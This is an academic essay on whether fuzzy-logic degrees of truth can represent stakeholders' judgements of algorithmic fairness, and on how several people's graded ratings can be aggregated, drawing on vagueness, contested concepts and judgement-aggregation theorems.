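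Marra shows that in Łukasiewicz logic, taking some statements as wholly true can fix exact intermediate truth values for other statements. For example, if "the program is fair if and only if it is not fair" is wholly true, the truth value of "the program is fair" must be 0.5. More generally, a maximally consistent set of statements, to which nothing can be added without contradiction, fixes an exact value for every statement. A precise number could therefore come from judgements that contain no numbers. But the critic can ask why we should accept that particular set, and few stakeholders have opinions detailed enough to determine one.

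A more practical reply is that the numbers belong to a model. Cook argues in *Vagueness and mathematical precision* that a formal theory of a vague language includes some machinery that only makes the model easier to use, just as a globe has a stand although the Earth doesn't. The difference between 0.7 and 0.68 may represent nothing real, while the difference between 0.7 and 0.2 does. Smith's theory, "fuzzy plurivaluationism", likewise allows several acceptable assignments of truth values rather than a single correct one.

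This reply is reasonable only if the conclusions don't depend on the arbitrary details. B. Chandrasekaran, another commentator on Elkan's article, described a test of this on Mycin, an early medical expert system. Researchers made the numbers in its rules much coarser, and it solved the same cases as well as before, because the knowledge in the rules was strong enough that fine differences between the numbers didn't matter.

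The same test applies to a fairness formula. In Łukasiewicz logic with s at 0.8, a discrimination value of 0.20 gives a fairness of 1, and 0.22 gives 0.98. In Product logic, raising the discrimination value from 0 to 0.02 reduces fairness from 1 to 0. The precision is harmless in the Łukasiewicz case, but the Product result depends entirely on a difference that no stakeholder could judge reliably.

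### How people combine graded judgements

Experiments on other vague words suggest that people don't follow any of the three rules consistently. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier (2011) showed 76 people a picture of five men of different heights. About 45 per cent agreed that the man of medium height was "tall and not tall", although only a quarter agreed that he was "not tall". Given this result, the minimum's value of 0.5 for a borderline contradiction seems less absurd, and the Łukasiewicz value of 0 less natural.

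It also conflicts with every t-norm if we treat the shares of people as truth values, because under a t-norm a conjunction is never truer than its least true part. One explanation is that people understand "tall and not tall" as "tall in one way but not in another". This reading would be even more natural for "fair and not fair", since a program can have equal selection rates and unequal error rates.

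James Hampton found a similar pattern in 1988. People were more willing to call chess a "sport which is a game" than a "sport". The phrase apparently brought to mind a combined category that chess fits well, so their answers depended on the meaning of the words as well as on how they rated chess as a sport and as a game.

Other experiments suggest that people let strengths compensate for weaknesses. Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann and Peter Zysno (1980), in *Latent Connectives in Human Decision Making*, asked people to rate tiles on two separate qualities and overall. Neither the minimum nor the product predicted the overall ratings well. They proposed a "compensatory and" instead:

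(xy)^(1−γ) × (x + y − xy)^γ

Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls the amount of compensation. If x is 0.5, y is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the result is 0.6, whereas no t-norm could give more than 0.5. A stakeholder who combined judgements this way would fit none of the three logics that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos offer.

Experts' rules for combining evidence may also vary with the subject. Chandrasekaran and his colleagues found that physicians combined evidence differently from one diagnosis to another, and therefore recorded separate rules for each context. Chandrasekaran also cited Willett Kempton's research on how people grade everyday categories, such as mugs and cups, as a reason to doubt that people follow the axioms of fuzzy set theory.

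None of these experiments concerned algorithmic fairness. A framework meant to represent stakeholders' beliefs needs some evidence that they would accept its conclusions, even though a formula doesn't have to copy people's habits. Chandrasekaran notes that people often reason badly about probability, and nobody would build those mistakes into a machine. Researchers could ask the same people to rate "the program treats men and women alike", "the program treats older and younger applicants alike", and the two statements together. If the joint rating were often higher than the lower of the separate ratings, no t-norm would represent what those people believed.

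## Can degrees of truth represent disagreement about what is fair?

Even if people did combine graded judgements by the rules of one of the three logics, it would still be unclear whether "fair" is a word that should have a degree of truth. The case for saying that it should has three premises:

1. Fairness admits of more and less, since one hiring program can be fairer than another.
2. No sharp line separates tolerable disparities from intolerable ones.
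3. A yes-or-no verdict throws away information and encourages people to adopt arbitrary cut-offs.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos rely mainly on the third premise. All three are partly right, but they support using degrees of truth only for some kinds of judgement.

### "Fairer than" and "fair"

Even when one thing can be fuller or fairer than another, "full" or "fair" may still be simply true or false of each. A glass that is nine-tenths full is fuller than one that is half full, but neither is full. People who think that a fair program must treat the groups exactly alike use "fair" in the same way. For them, a program with a gap of 0.05 between the groups is fairer, meaning closer to fairness, than one with a gap of 0.3, but both are unfair.

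In Product logic, the fuzzy definition of fairness assigns a fairness of 0 to biases of both 0.05 and 0.3. Łukasiewicz logic can instead rate unequal programs as wholly fair. If s is 0.8, gaps of 0.05 and 0.15 are both within the tolerance, so both programs are wholly fair even though the first is closer to equality. In each logic, the programs can still be ranked by their gaps, but measuring a gap does not require fuzzy logic.

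Someone who only needs a ranking, such as a company choosing between two programs, might be able to use "fairer than" and drop the word "fair". Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, notes that a moral theory without on/off terms such as "permissible" would have no moral vagueness. But a regulator deciding whether to stop a program needs more than a ranking, so it matters whether "fair" has borderline cases.

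### Where tolerable disparity ends

In one of Schoenfield's examples, a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is hard to believe that 31 seconds is permissible and 32 is not. In Wen's example, many people think killing one person is wrong if it saves five others and permissible if it saves a billion. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, asks whether there is an exact millisecond at which a developing human acquires a higher moral status than a cat. Similarly, in the series of hiring programs that each select one fewer person from group B, it is hard to believe that the gap between groups becomes unfair at an exact size.

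Some standards of fairness have a sharp boundary. Under the test by Ignatiev and colleagues, a single decision that depends on gender makes a model unfair. A stakeholder who holds that view could use a value of 0.7 only to express doubt about whether the model passes.

The second premise makes degrees of truth a reasonable explanation where there is no obvious boundary, but not the only one. According to epistemicism, vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne, 2022) defends this view for moral words against several recent objections. If it is correct, "a gap of 0.12 is tolerable" is either true or false, and a number between 0 and 1 could only express how confident someone is that it is true. Another common view is that speakers have never settled the boundary, so some sentences are neither true nor false. This view doesn't require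 numbers either.

### What a yes-or-no verdict loses

Moral philosophers have debated whether an all-or-nothing verdict leaves something out. Peterson, in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, considers whether to give Alice 100 units of wellbeing and Bob 50, or to give each of them 60. The first option produces more total wellbeing (150 against 120), and the second produces more equality. Peterson thinks both considerations count and neither reduces to the other. He concludes that each option is "a little bit right and a little bit wrong".

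Peterson's main argument is that an all-or-nothing verdict involves a "deontic leap", meaning that it ignores a consideration that still applies. If a football team wins by three goals to one, the loser's goal makes no difference to who won, but Peterson says that in ethics every consideration that applies has to count in the final verdict.

Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, reply that nothing is lost if we state the separate judgements alongside the verdict. We can say that the first option is right in terms of wellbeing, wrong in terms of equality, and permissible overall. They add that verdicts have to guide action and assign blame. Someone who asks what to do gets little help from hearing that no option is entirely right. And if people deserve blame for any act that is partly wrong, they could be blameworthy whatever they did.

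The same reply weakens the third premise. An auditor can publish the selection and error rates alongside a pass or fail. A truth value also discards information. In Łukasiewicz logic, a fairness of 0.8 could come from s = 1 and e = 0.2, or from s = e = 0.6. The complaint about arbitrary cut-offs is stronger, but a truth value only postpones the problem if someone later has to decide whether 0.8 is enough.

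Even if Peterson were right that rightness comes in degrees, it would not follow that we need fuzzy logic. "This option is right to degree 0.6" can be wholly true, just as "this suitcase weighs 30 kilograms" can be. Peterson's degrees measure how right an act is, and ordinary two-valued logic can handle statements about them. *Degrees and Dimensions of Rightness* (2016) also distinguishes the claim that several factors determine whether an act is right from the claim that rightness comes in degrees.

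### A borderline case or a dispute

The premises also leave out disagreement between people. A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary, and contested if people disagree about what it should cover. Suppose two panels of ten people rate how true it is that a program treats two groups differently, and s is 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | All ten say 0.5 | Five say 0 and five say 1 |
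| Average rating | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fairness calculated from the average | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairness calculated from each person's rating | 0.7 for everyone | 1 for five people, 0.2 for the other five |
| What the members think of the case | It is borderline | It is clear |

The first panel could agree on a cut-off without anyone giving up a firm conviction. Nobody on the second panel believes the degree of fairness is 0.7, and any cut-off would favour one side.

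Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes of the second kind are endless but still reasonable. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, where one team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in height, swerve or spin. There are no points or official judges, and the champions are whoever plays the game best. Every good bowler needs some of each quality, so the supporters disagree about which matter most, and each group calls its own team the true champions.

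An essentially contested concept, in Gallie's sense, must express approval of an achievement that has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. The achievement must also be open to change as circumstances change, and people who use the word must recognise that others dispute their use of it. "Fair" fits this description well. An applicant may care most about error rates and a regulator about selection rates, and each usually knows that the other disagrees. Gallie's own examples include social justice, which he thinks has two rival descriptions: people should get what they merit, or everyone who co-operates should have what a worthwhile life requires. The first suggests comparing qualified applicants, while the second might suggest looking at which groups end up without work.

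Gallie doubted that a scoring system could work in his championship, because there was no general principle for deciding which team had done best in its own style. A single truth value for "fair" would be this kind of scoring system.

He also called contested concepts "persistently vague", by which he meant that the proper use of such a concept today is no sure guide to its proper use in a new situation. New technology could change what a regulator thinks fairness requires, even if every current case were clear. Researchers would then have to consult stakeholders again, however precise their earlier answers were.

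Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply Gallie's idea to machine learning. They distinguish a construct, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, from the method researchers use to measure it. In their view, debates about fairness measures often look like technical disagreements about how to measure one construct when they are really about values.

Their best-known example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly gave high scores to black defendants more often than to white ones. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Invented figures show how both statements can be true:

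| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| Defendants whom the program labels high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Share of high-risk defendants who reoffend | 45/60 = 0.75 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high risk | 15/40 = 0.375 | 5/70 = 0.07 |

In Product logic, discrimination has a value of 0 by the company's measure and 0.81 by the critics' measure. Both sides could accept every number in the table without regarding the case as borderline. A compromise value of 0.4 would hide their disagreement.

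The fuzzy framework can represent such a dispute if each side chooses its own property M for comparing groups. The two values, 0 and 0.81, then show how far the program departs from each standard, and the choices of M show what the sides disagree about. The hiring questionnaire collects overall ratings of discrimination instead, so a rating of 0.4 could be a borderline judgement by one standard or a compromise between two.

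Even if the two sides mean different things by "fair", using different words would not end their disagreement. A court can use only one set of scores for a defendant, so people would still argue about which measure should decide. Separate words would make fairness measures clearer, though, and Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state which understanding of fairness they are measuring. Gallie considered a similar objection, that supporters who admire fast bowling and those who admire straight bowling aren't really competing. He answered that all the teams are trying to carry on the play of the same earlier team or tradition, which they all accept as a model.

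To find out which kind of disagreement they are dealing with, researchers could give everyone the full results, collect ratings, and then ask whether someone who gave a very different rating would be making a mistake. People who regard a case as borderline should be more tolerant of other answers than people defending a principle.

### Several dimensions and one scale

A single person can also care about several aspects of fairness without knowing how to trade them off. Suppose a company can choose between two hiring programs:

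| | Gap in selection rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Program X | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Program Y | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A stakeholder might say that neither X nor Y is fairer overall, but this need not mean that they are equally fair. If they were, reducing X's selection gap to 0.04 would make X fairer than Y, yet the stakeholder may still hesitate to call it fairer. Two options are incommensurate if neither is better and they are not equally good. Elson adds in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that each is typically better in some ways.

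No single scale can represent this relation, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that this is true even if the numbers show only rank. If we join "the selection rates are alike" and "the error rates are alike" with the Łukasiewicz "and", X and Y both score 0.95 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.70, but the improved X scores 0.71 and so ranks above Y. In Gödel logic, all three programs score 0.75, which makes them equally fair. X would still score 0.75 if its selection gap fell to 0.

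The philosopher John Broome has argued that apparent incommensurability is vagueness about which option is better. A series of programs can illustrate his argument. They all have a false negative gap of 0.10, but their selection gap falls from 0.60 in the first to 0 in the last. The first is less fair than program Y on both measures, and most people would call the last one fairer than Y, but somewhere in the middle it is hard to say which is fairer.

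Suppose the programs in the middle are incommensurate with Y, so that it is false that they are fairer and false that they are less fair. This zone is unlikely to have sharp boundaries, so near one end there should be programs for which "less fair than Y" is false, while "fairer than Y" is neither true nor false. Broome's "collapsing principle" rules this out. As Gustafsson (2018) states it in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, if it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then it is true that x is more F than y. It would therefore be true that these programs are fairer than Y. Broome concludes that vagueness rules out incommensurability, so it must be indeterminate whether the programs in the middle are fairer than Y.

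The collapsing principle has attracted a lot of criticism. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* argues that it leads to a contradiction if any word has a borderline case, which makes it "either false or empty". Gustafsson rejects that argument but still finds the principle implausible. Herlitz and Andersson's *A more plausible collapsing principle* (2018) proposes a weaker version to avoid the usual counterexamples. Elson's other paper defends the vagueness view without the principle, so the view may survive even if the principle fails.

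Supporters of fuzzy logic have their own reason to reject the principle. In Broome's version for degrees of truth, "X is fairer than Y" is wholly true whenever it is truer than "Y is fairer than X", so the two statements could never be true to degrees 0.6 and 0.4.

The outcome of this debate makes little difference to the design of a fairness score. Giving each program a single number misrepresents X and Y whether they are incommensurate or it is vague which is fairer. If it is vague, scores of 0.72 and 0.70 would wrongly imply that one program is definitely fairer. Someone who accepts Broome's conclusion but not his principle could instead give a truth value to the comparison itself, such as 0.6 for "X is fairer than Y".

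The simplest remedy is to report a separate truth value for each dimension, and to call one program fairer than another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The improved X is then fairer than the original X, but neither is fairer than Y. Peterson also denies that there is an exact exchange rate between moral considerations, but then combines them into an overall degree of rightness. Andrić and Tanyi question how this is possible. They suggest that when options cannot be ranked, choosing any of them is permissible.

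Some people will have clear priorities and could choose by ranking the dimensions, without a combined score. For example, anyone who cared most about correct positive decisions, as the MAMMOth stakeholders did in finance, could choose Y.

### Three readings of a stakeholder's 0.7

What a rating means also depends on what one thinks moral judgements are. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Relativists believe that moral statements are true or false only by the standards of a person or community. Expressivists believe that moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as approval, instead of describing facts. If a stakeholder rates "the program is fair" at 0.7, they could interpret the rating as follows:

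| | Meaning of 0.7 | If someone else says 0.3 | What a survey can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | An estimate of how fair the program really is | At least one of them is wrong | What people think, which is at most evidence |
| Relativist | How fair it is by this person's standards | Both may be right by their own standards | The standards, and so what is fair by them |
| Expressivist | Fairly strong acceptance of the program | Their attitudes differ | How strong people's attitudes are |

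Schoenfield illustrates the realist's doubts about surveys with a couple who agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". After a night of analysis, they conclude with relief that the abortion counts as "permissible" in that usage. Schoenfield finds it absurd that such data could settle a moral question, although they might settle whether someone is bald. A realist would also find it absurd for a researcher to answer an applicant's complaint with the average questionnaire response.

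For a realist, then, a small change in how people use a moral word can't change which acts it applies to. Schoenfield argues that any remaining vagueness must be in morality itself, and would persist "even if we spoke a perfect language and were omniscient". Many philosophers reject this kind of vagueness, and Schoenfield accepts that they may instead treat the argument as a reason to doubt realism or moral vagueness. What counts as rude depends on local convention, so a realist who accepts this argument could still use a survey to learn whether an interview question is insulting, even if not whether insulting people is wrong.

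The relativist reading suits the framework best, because Krasanakis and Papadopoulos want truth values to change with the people and the setting. But it can make disagreement disappear. If the company and the applicants each mean "fair by our standards", the company's rating of 0.7 doesn't conflict with the applicants' 0.3, although both sides think they are arguing about the same thing.

An expressivist takes a judgment of fairness to express approval, and there is no obvious reason why strengths of approval should combine by fuzzy logic's rules for truth values. Someone may moderately approve of how a program treats women and of how it treats older applicants, but still reject it because a machine makes the decisions.

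All three could accept the more modest statement that the program is fair to degree 0.7 by the standards these stakeholders gave. This is a claim about a program and a set of standards, and researchers can check it. A realist will also ask whether the standards are any good, which researchers cannot tell from the number.

### False precision

People have long given moral qualities numbers. Constantinescu notes in *Moral Vagueness* that the Pythagoreans assigned the number 4 to justice, and that Plato's Socrates calculated a difference of 729 between the just and the unjust man in pleasure and pain. Aristotle advised settling for a rough indication of the truth about such matters.

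The political form of this objection is more serious. A number can make a choice between values look like a measurement, and people who can't follow the mathematics then find it harder to object. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the technical debate over COMPAS hid this choice from the people it affected most. They also criticise Northpointe for saying its scores came from an "objective method", because every such method depends on assumptions. Bian and You warn against relying on "frothy mathematical equations" that ignore social meaning.

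Supporters of the fuzzy framework can reply that the usual alternative is worse. A company that accepts a gap of 20 percentage points "because that is the standard" gives its critics little to argue with. If the tolerance follows from a published value of s, critics can ask who chose that value and why. Jacobs and Wallach support this part of the reply, since they want researchers to make their assumptions explicit and test them.

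The reply works only if people can see the assumptions and understand their effects. A formula with two numbers, both published, probably meets this condition, but the questionnaire's neural network does not. The "business necessity" clause shows that even a written rule can mislead people.

Reporting a range would also help. If s is 0.9 and stakeholders' ratings of discrimination run from 0.3 to 0.5, fairness in Łukasiewicz logic runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Reporting only 0.7 would hide how much the result depends on whose rating one uses.

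Researchers should also compare the result with what people say in their own words. Jacobs and Wallach describe Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who received a low score from a statistical model despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. That conflict suggests that the score did not fully measure her teaching. Similarly, if people call a program unacceptable in interviews but their ratings imply a fairness of 0.9, the formula probably leaves out something that matters to them.

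### Which judgements suit degrees

A degree of truth is most useful when people know the facts, agree on what they are judging, and can place cases along a single line but find no natural boundary on it. Many of the judgements that go into a fairness assessment are not like this, and researchers should record them in another form:

| Judgement | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| "The gap in false negative rates is large" | A degree of truth |
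| "These two applicants have similar savings" | A degree of truth |
| "Error rates matter more than selection rates" | A ranking, with a record of who holds it |
| "The program must never use gender" | A yes-or-no rule |
| "The program probably uses gender" | A probability |
| "X is fairer on selection and Y is fairer on errors" | A separate value for each dimension |
| "Nobody should build this system" | An objection in words |

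The second row is about savings rather than overall similarity because Jacobs and Wallach argue that the overall similarity of two people is contested. Applicants and lenders may disagree about whether a past debt makes two people different. They would have to agree on which features count before a degree of similarity meant much.

"The program is fair" can have a degree of truth only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Suppose a stakeholder decides that fairness in hiring means equal chances for qualified applicants, and the program selects 90 per cent of the qualified applicants in group A and 70 per cent of those in group B. The stakeholder may reasonably consider this a borderline case and rate the statement at 0.7. Another stakeholder, who thinks fairness requires the two groups to have equal selection rates overall, should rate a different statement.

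## How can the graded judgements of several people be combined?

People who share a standard of fairness can still rate the same program differently. The formula for worst-case bias takes one value for group membership (s) and one for discrimination (e), and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos leave stakeholders to negotiate when their answers conflict. They also offer an alternative, a program that learns from rated examples. If five people rate one case differently, training a network to minimise the squared error moves its output towards the mean of their ratings, while minimising the absolute error moves it towards the median. Whoever programs the network therefore chooses how to combine the opinions, perhaps without realising it.

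### Four rules and one panel

Suppose five people rate how true it is that the hiring program treats the two groups differently. A manager says 0.1, a developer 0.2, a regulator 0.3, and two applicants from group B say 0.8 and 0.9. Assume that they all apply the same standard, so that a single value makes sense. The table shows four ways of combining their ratings and the fairness value each gives in Łukasiewicz logic with s at 0.8.

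| Rule | Combined value of e | Fairness | Value of e if both applicants had said 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Mean with the applicants counted twice | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The last column shows the effect of the applicants' complaint, which nearly doubles the mean but does not change the median. If the other three people keep their ratings, the two applicants cannot raise the median above 0.3.

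For ratings of discrimination, the minimum uses the rating of whoever sees the least discrimination. Here that is the manager, and the program counts as completely fair. The minimum may look protective because of its association with Rawls, but the maximum is the rule that protects the most critical person. It gives a discrimination rating of 0.9 and a fairness of 0.3. Either rule lets one person decide the result, by clearing a program under the minimum or condemning it under the maximum.

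### Combining the parts or the conclusions

A panel can combine its members' values of s and e and then calculate the bias, or it can calculate each person's bias first and average the results. The two methods often give different answers. The table shows two pairs of people, with each person's ratings in the order (s, e).

| | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of s and mean of e | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
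| Bias from the means, Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias from the means, Product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bias from the means, Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the two people's own biases | 0.5 | 0 |

The means are the same in both columns but the average conclusions differ, so no logic or other formula that uses only the means can give the correct average conclusion for both.

The right-hand column is awkward for Gödel and Product logic. One person thinks the group is socially separate but treated alike, and the other thinks it is treated differently but not separate, so each concludes that there is no bias. Yet the combined bias is above 0, and strong negation then makes the fairness 0. A program that both people consider completely fair is therefore rated completely unfair.

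In Gödel logic, calculating the degree of bias from the means of s and e never understates the average of people's individual conclusions, and in Łukasiewicz logic it never overstates that average. In Product logic, the average conclusion equals the product of the means plus the covariance of s and e. The covariance is positive when people who give high values for one tend to give high values for the other.

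Legal theorists know a yes-or-no version of this problem as the discursive dilemma or doctrinal paradox. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, describes a court that must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it:

| | Contract? | Breach? | For the plaintiff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | Yes | No | No |
| Another judge | No | Yes | No |
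| The remaining judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean, with "yes" as 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for ruling for the plaintiff, but a majority also rejects the ruling. Averaging the judgements removes this conflict in Łukasiewicz logic. The average judgement is 2/3 for each reason, and Łukasiewicz logic combines them as 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is exactly the average verdict. Product logic gives 4/9 and Gödel logic gives 2/3, so neither matches the average verdict.

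In Łukasiewicz logic, the two methods agree only if s + e is at least 1 for everyone, or at most 1 for everyone. In the fairness formula, e exceeds a person's tolerance when s + e is above 1, so the order of combining makes no difference when everyone places the disparity outside their own tolerance, or everyone places it inside. Therefore, if all members of a panel reach the same value for bias, the means of s and e also give that value. This is a good reason to prefer Łukasiewicz logic when a panel uses the mean.

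The court still faces its dilemma if it uses the median, because the median of yes-or-no answers is the majority's answer. It also faces the dilemma if it takes the mean and then applies a cut-off of 0.5 to each value, because 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33 become yes, yes and no again. *From Degrees of Belief to Beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2014) proves a related impossibility theorem about converting degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs.

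Combining the parts lets the panel publish reasons that lead to its verdict, while combining the conclusions stays closer to what people think of the program overall. Researchers could ask for both, since a large gap between the results would show that the panel disagrees about the tolerance.

### What the theorems rule out

Many rules other than the mean can also produce these conflicts. In *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, Pauly and van Hees (2006) study "local" rules, under which the group's judgement of a statement depends only on the members' judgements of that statement. They prove that the only local rules that always give logically consistent results are dictatorships, which always copy the same member's judgements.

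Herzberg (2015), in *Universal algebra for general aggregation theory*, describes Pauly and van Hees's impossibility theorems as covering logics with any finite number of truth values, so adding a few intermediate answers, as in a questionnaire that offers only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, does not avoid them. For fixed scales in general, Szegedy and Xu (2018), in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, show that a computer can determine whether a given set of connected questions forces a dictatorship.

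With every number from 0 to 1 available, the result depends on the logic. Duddy and Piggins (2009), in *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, require the group's ratings to respect logical consequence in a weak sense: the value of "S and E" must be at least the t-norm of the values of S and E, and no higher than either of them. They add two conditions:

- **Independence:** the group's value for a statement depends only on the members' values for that statement.
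- **Unanimity:** if all members give identical ratings throughout, the group adopts them.

A member has a veto if the group gives a statement 0 whenever that member does. For closely connected statements, such as S, E and "S and E", a rule that gives no member a veto exists if and only if the t-norm can combine two values above 0 into 0. This is possible in Łukasiewicz logic, where 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, but not in Gödel or Product logic.

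The proof is short when the panel consists of one applicant and one manager:

1. Independence and unanimity together force the group to use the same rule for all three statements.
2. Suppose the applicant rates S at 1 and E at 0, while the manager rates S at 0 and E at 1. Both rate "S and E" at 0, so the group does too.
3. The t-norm of the group's values for S and E must then be 0. In Gödel and Product logic, this requires one of those values to be 0. If it is the value of E, the applicant's 0 has defeated the manager's 1. If it is the value of S, the manager's 0 has defeated the applicant's 1.
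4. A 0 that defeats a 1 also defeats anything lower, because the group cannot rate "S and E" above S. Its author has a veto.

In a fairness assessment, the person with the veto can clear any system by rating its discrimination at 0. The theorem does not determine who has the veto, so that person could be the company's representative.

In Łukasiewicz logic, the mean meets all the conditions and gives nobody a veto. The rule that Duddy and Piggins use in their proof is less attractive. With Łukasiewicz logic, one form of the rule returns the lowest rating if all are above 0.5, the highest if all are below 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise, so ninety-nine ratings of 1 and one of 0.4 would give 0.5. The rule is only meant to prove that an alternative to a veto exists.

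The fairness framework is stricter than this model, because its formula fixes the exact value of bias instead of a lower limit. Herzberg proved that under the strict requirement in Łukasiewicz logic, a single rule that applies to every statement, simple or compound, must be a weighted mean. The only weighted means that qualify give one person all the weight. Herzberg mistakenly concludes that every weighted mean qualifies, which would leave infinitely many alternatives to dictatorship. Suppose one person has weight w and rates S at 1, while everyone else rates it at 0. The group's value for S is w. Each person's value for "S and S" is the same as for S, so the group's value for "S and S" should also be w. But in Łukasiewicz logic it is 2w − 1, or 0 if that is negative, which equals w only if w is 0 or 1.

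The other two logics have rules that pass the strict test for bias. In Gödel logic, the minimum of everyone's biases always equals the bias that follows from the minimum of s and the minimum of e. In Product logic, the geometric mean has the same property. Both rules give every member a veto, as we would expect from Duddy and Piggins's theorem. The geometric mean of the panel's five ratings of discrimination is 0.34, but it would fall to 0 if the manager's rating were 0 instead of 0.1.

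Two other solutions change the logic or the conditions. Uhl (2023), in *Fuzzy Logic Based Judgment Aggregation*, uses Zadeh's rules for "and", "or" and "not", and shows that treating statements alike only to a limited extent gives consistent results for some kinds of questions and ratings. Porello (2017), in *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, proposes holding individuals to classical logic and the group to a weaker logic in which majority voting stays consistent. In some of these weaker logics, "and" requires the same people to support both parts. Since different majorities support "contract" and "breach", the court can accept each without accepting "contract and breach". This avoids a contradiction, but the court would find the result hard to explain to a plaintiff who had won on both points.

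For the fairness framework, the simplest solution is to stop requiring the same rule at every level. A panel can combine only its members' ratings of S, E and F, then use the formula to calculate bias from the combined ratings. No member then needs to be a dictator or have a veto. The calculated bias can differ from the average of the members' own conclusions, but Łukasiewicz logic and the mean keep that difference within predictable limits.

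### Merging whole positions

Stakeholders may disagree about which requirements to adopt as well as about numbers, and requirements such as "compare error rates" and "compare selection rates" cannot be averaged. Belief merging, a branch of AI research, deals with such conflicts by combining several equally reliable sources into one consistent position. A common method measures how far each possible position is from each person's beliefs, combines the distances, and chooses the position with the lowest total.

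Oliveira (2018), in *Propositional Belief Merging and Distributive Justice*, argues that the method for combining distances should reflect a theory of justice. In Oliveira's example, a group of friends must share one dish, but one of them cannot eat certain foods. An ordinary vote would ignore how much worse the outcome is for that person.

Suppose three managers want a hiring program to have equal false negative rates and never to use gender, and do not require equal selection rates. One applicant takes the opposite view on all three points. If we choose the position with the fewest total disagreements, we get the managers' position, with a total of 3, because the applicant disagrees with it on every point. Changing one point in the applicant's favour would raise the total to 5, with one disagreement for each manager and two for the applicant. But this compromise is better if we most want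 to reduce the largest number of disagreements for any one person, which falls from 3 to 2.

Viana and Alcântara (2017), in *Propositional Belief Merging with T-conorms*, combine the distances with a t-conorm, the fuzzy counterpart of "or". They prove that such rules belong to the egalitarian family rather than the utilitarian one. For example, we can divide the distances by 3 and combine them with x + y − xy, the t-conorm of Product logic. The managers' position then scores 1 and the compromise 0.90, so the compromise wins with the lower score. The method does not determine which of the three points to change.

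Krasanakis and Papadopoulos mention this work as belief merging in the class of logics they use, but Oliveira merges ordinary yes-or-no beliefs and uses the fuzzy operators only to combine the distances. A version for graded beliefs could use the difference between two ratings as their distance. For a single statement, minimising the sum of the distances gives the median rating, and minimising the greatest distance gives the midpoint between the lowest and highest ratings, which is 0.5 for the panel of five.

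Merging would help more with several connected statements, because it can take people's conclusions into account and still obey the formula. In the earlier example, two people gave ratings of (1, 1) and (0, 0), with biases of 1 and 0. The mean ratings are s = 0.5 and e = 0.5, which give a bias of 0 in Łukasiewicz logic. Adding up the differences in s, e and bias, this result is 2 away from the person who sees bias and only 1 away from the person who sees none. Setting s and e to 0.625 gives a bias of 0.25 and is 1.5 away from both. Other values of s and e are equally good by this measure, so the panel would still have to negotiate which to use.

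### Exaggerated answers

People who know how a panel combines ratings may stop giving honest ones. Suppose each of the five people wants the combined value of e to be as close as possible to their own honest rating. With the mean, the applicant whose honest rating is 0.8 can raise the result from 0.46 to 0.50 by saying 1. The others have similar reasons to exaggerate. Once the manager, the developer and the regulator all say 0 and both applicants say 1, the mean is 0.4 and nobody can gain by changing their answer. The mean is then just the share of people who said 1, as in a yes-or-no vote.

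With the median, people gain nothing by exaggerating their rating of a single statement. The applicant's rating of 0.8 is already above the median of 0.3, so raising it would not change the median, and lowering it enough to change the median would move the median further from 0.8. The minimum is much easier to manipulate, since the manager alone can reduce the combined value to 0.

The median loses some of this protection when people care about the calculated bias. Suppose three people give these honest ratings, and the panel uses Łukasiewicz logic:

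| | s | e | Own value for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Manager | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Regulator | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.5 | |

The medians of s and e give a bias of 0.1, which the applicant considers far too low. By raising their own s to 1, the applicant moves the median of s to 0.9 and the bias to 0.4. Calculating a bias from each person's answers and taking the median of the three would also give 0.4, without anyone exaggerating. A panel that expects strategic answers therefore has a reason to combine people's biases instead of their values for s and e.

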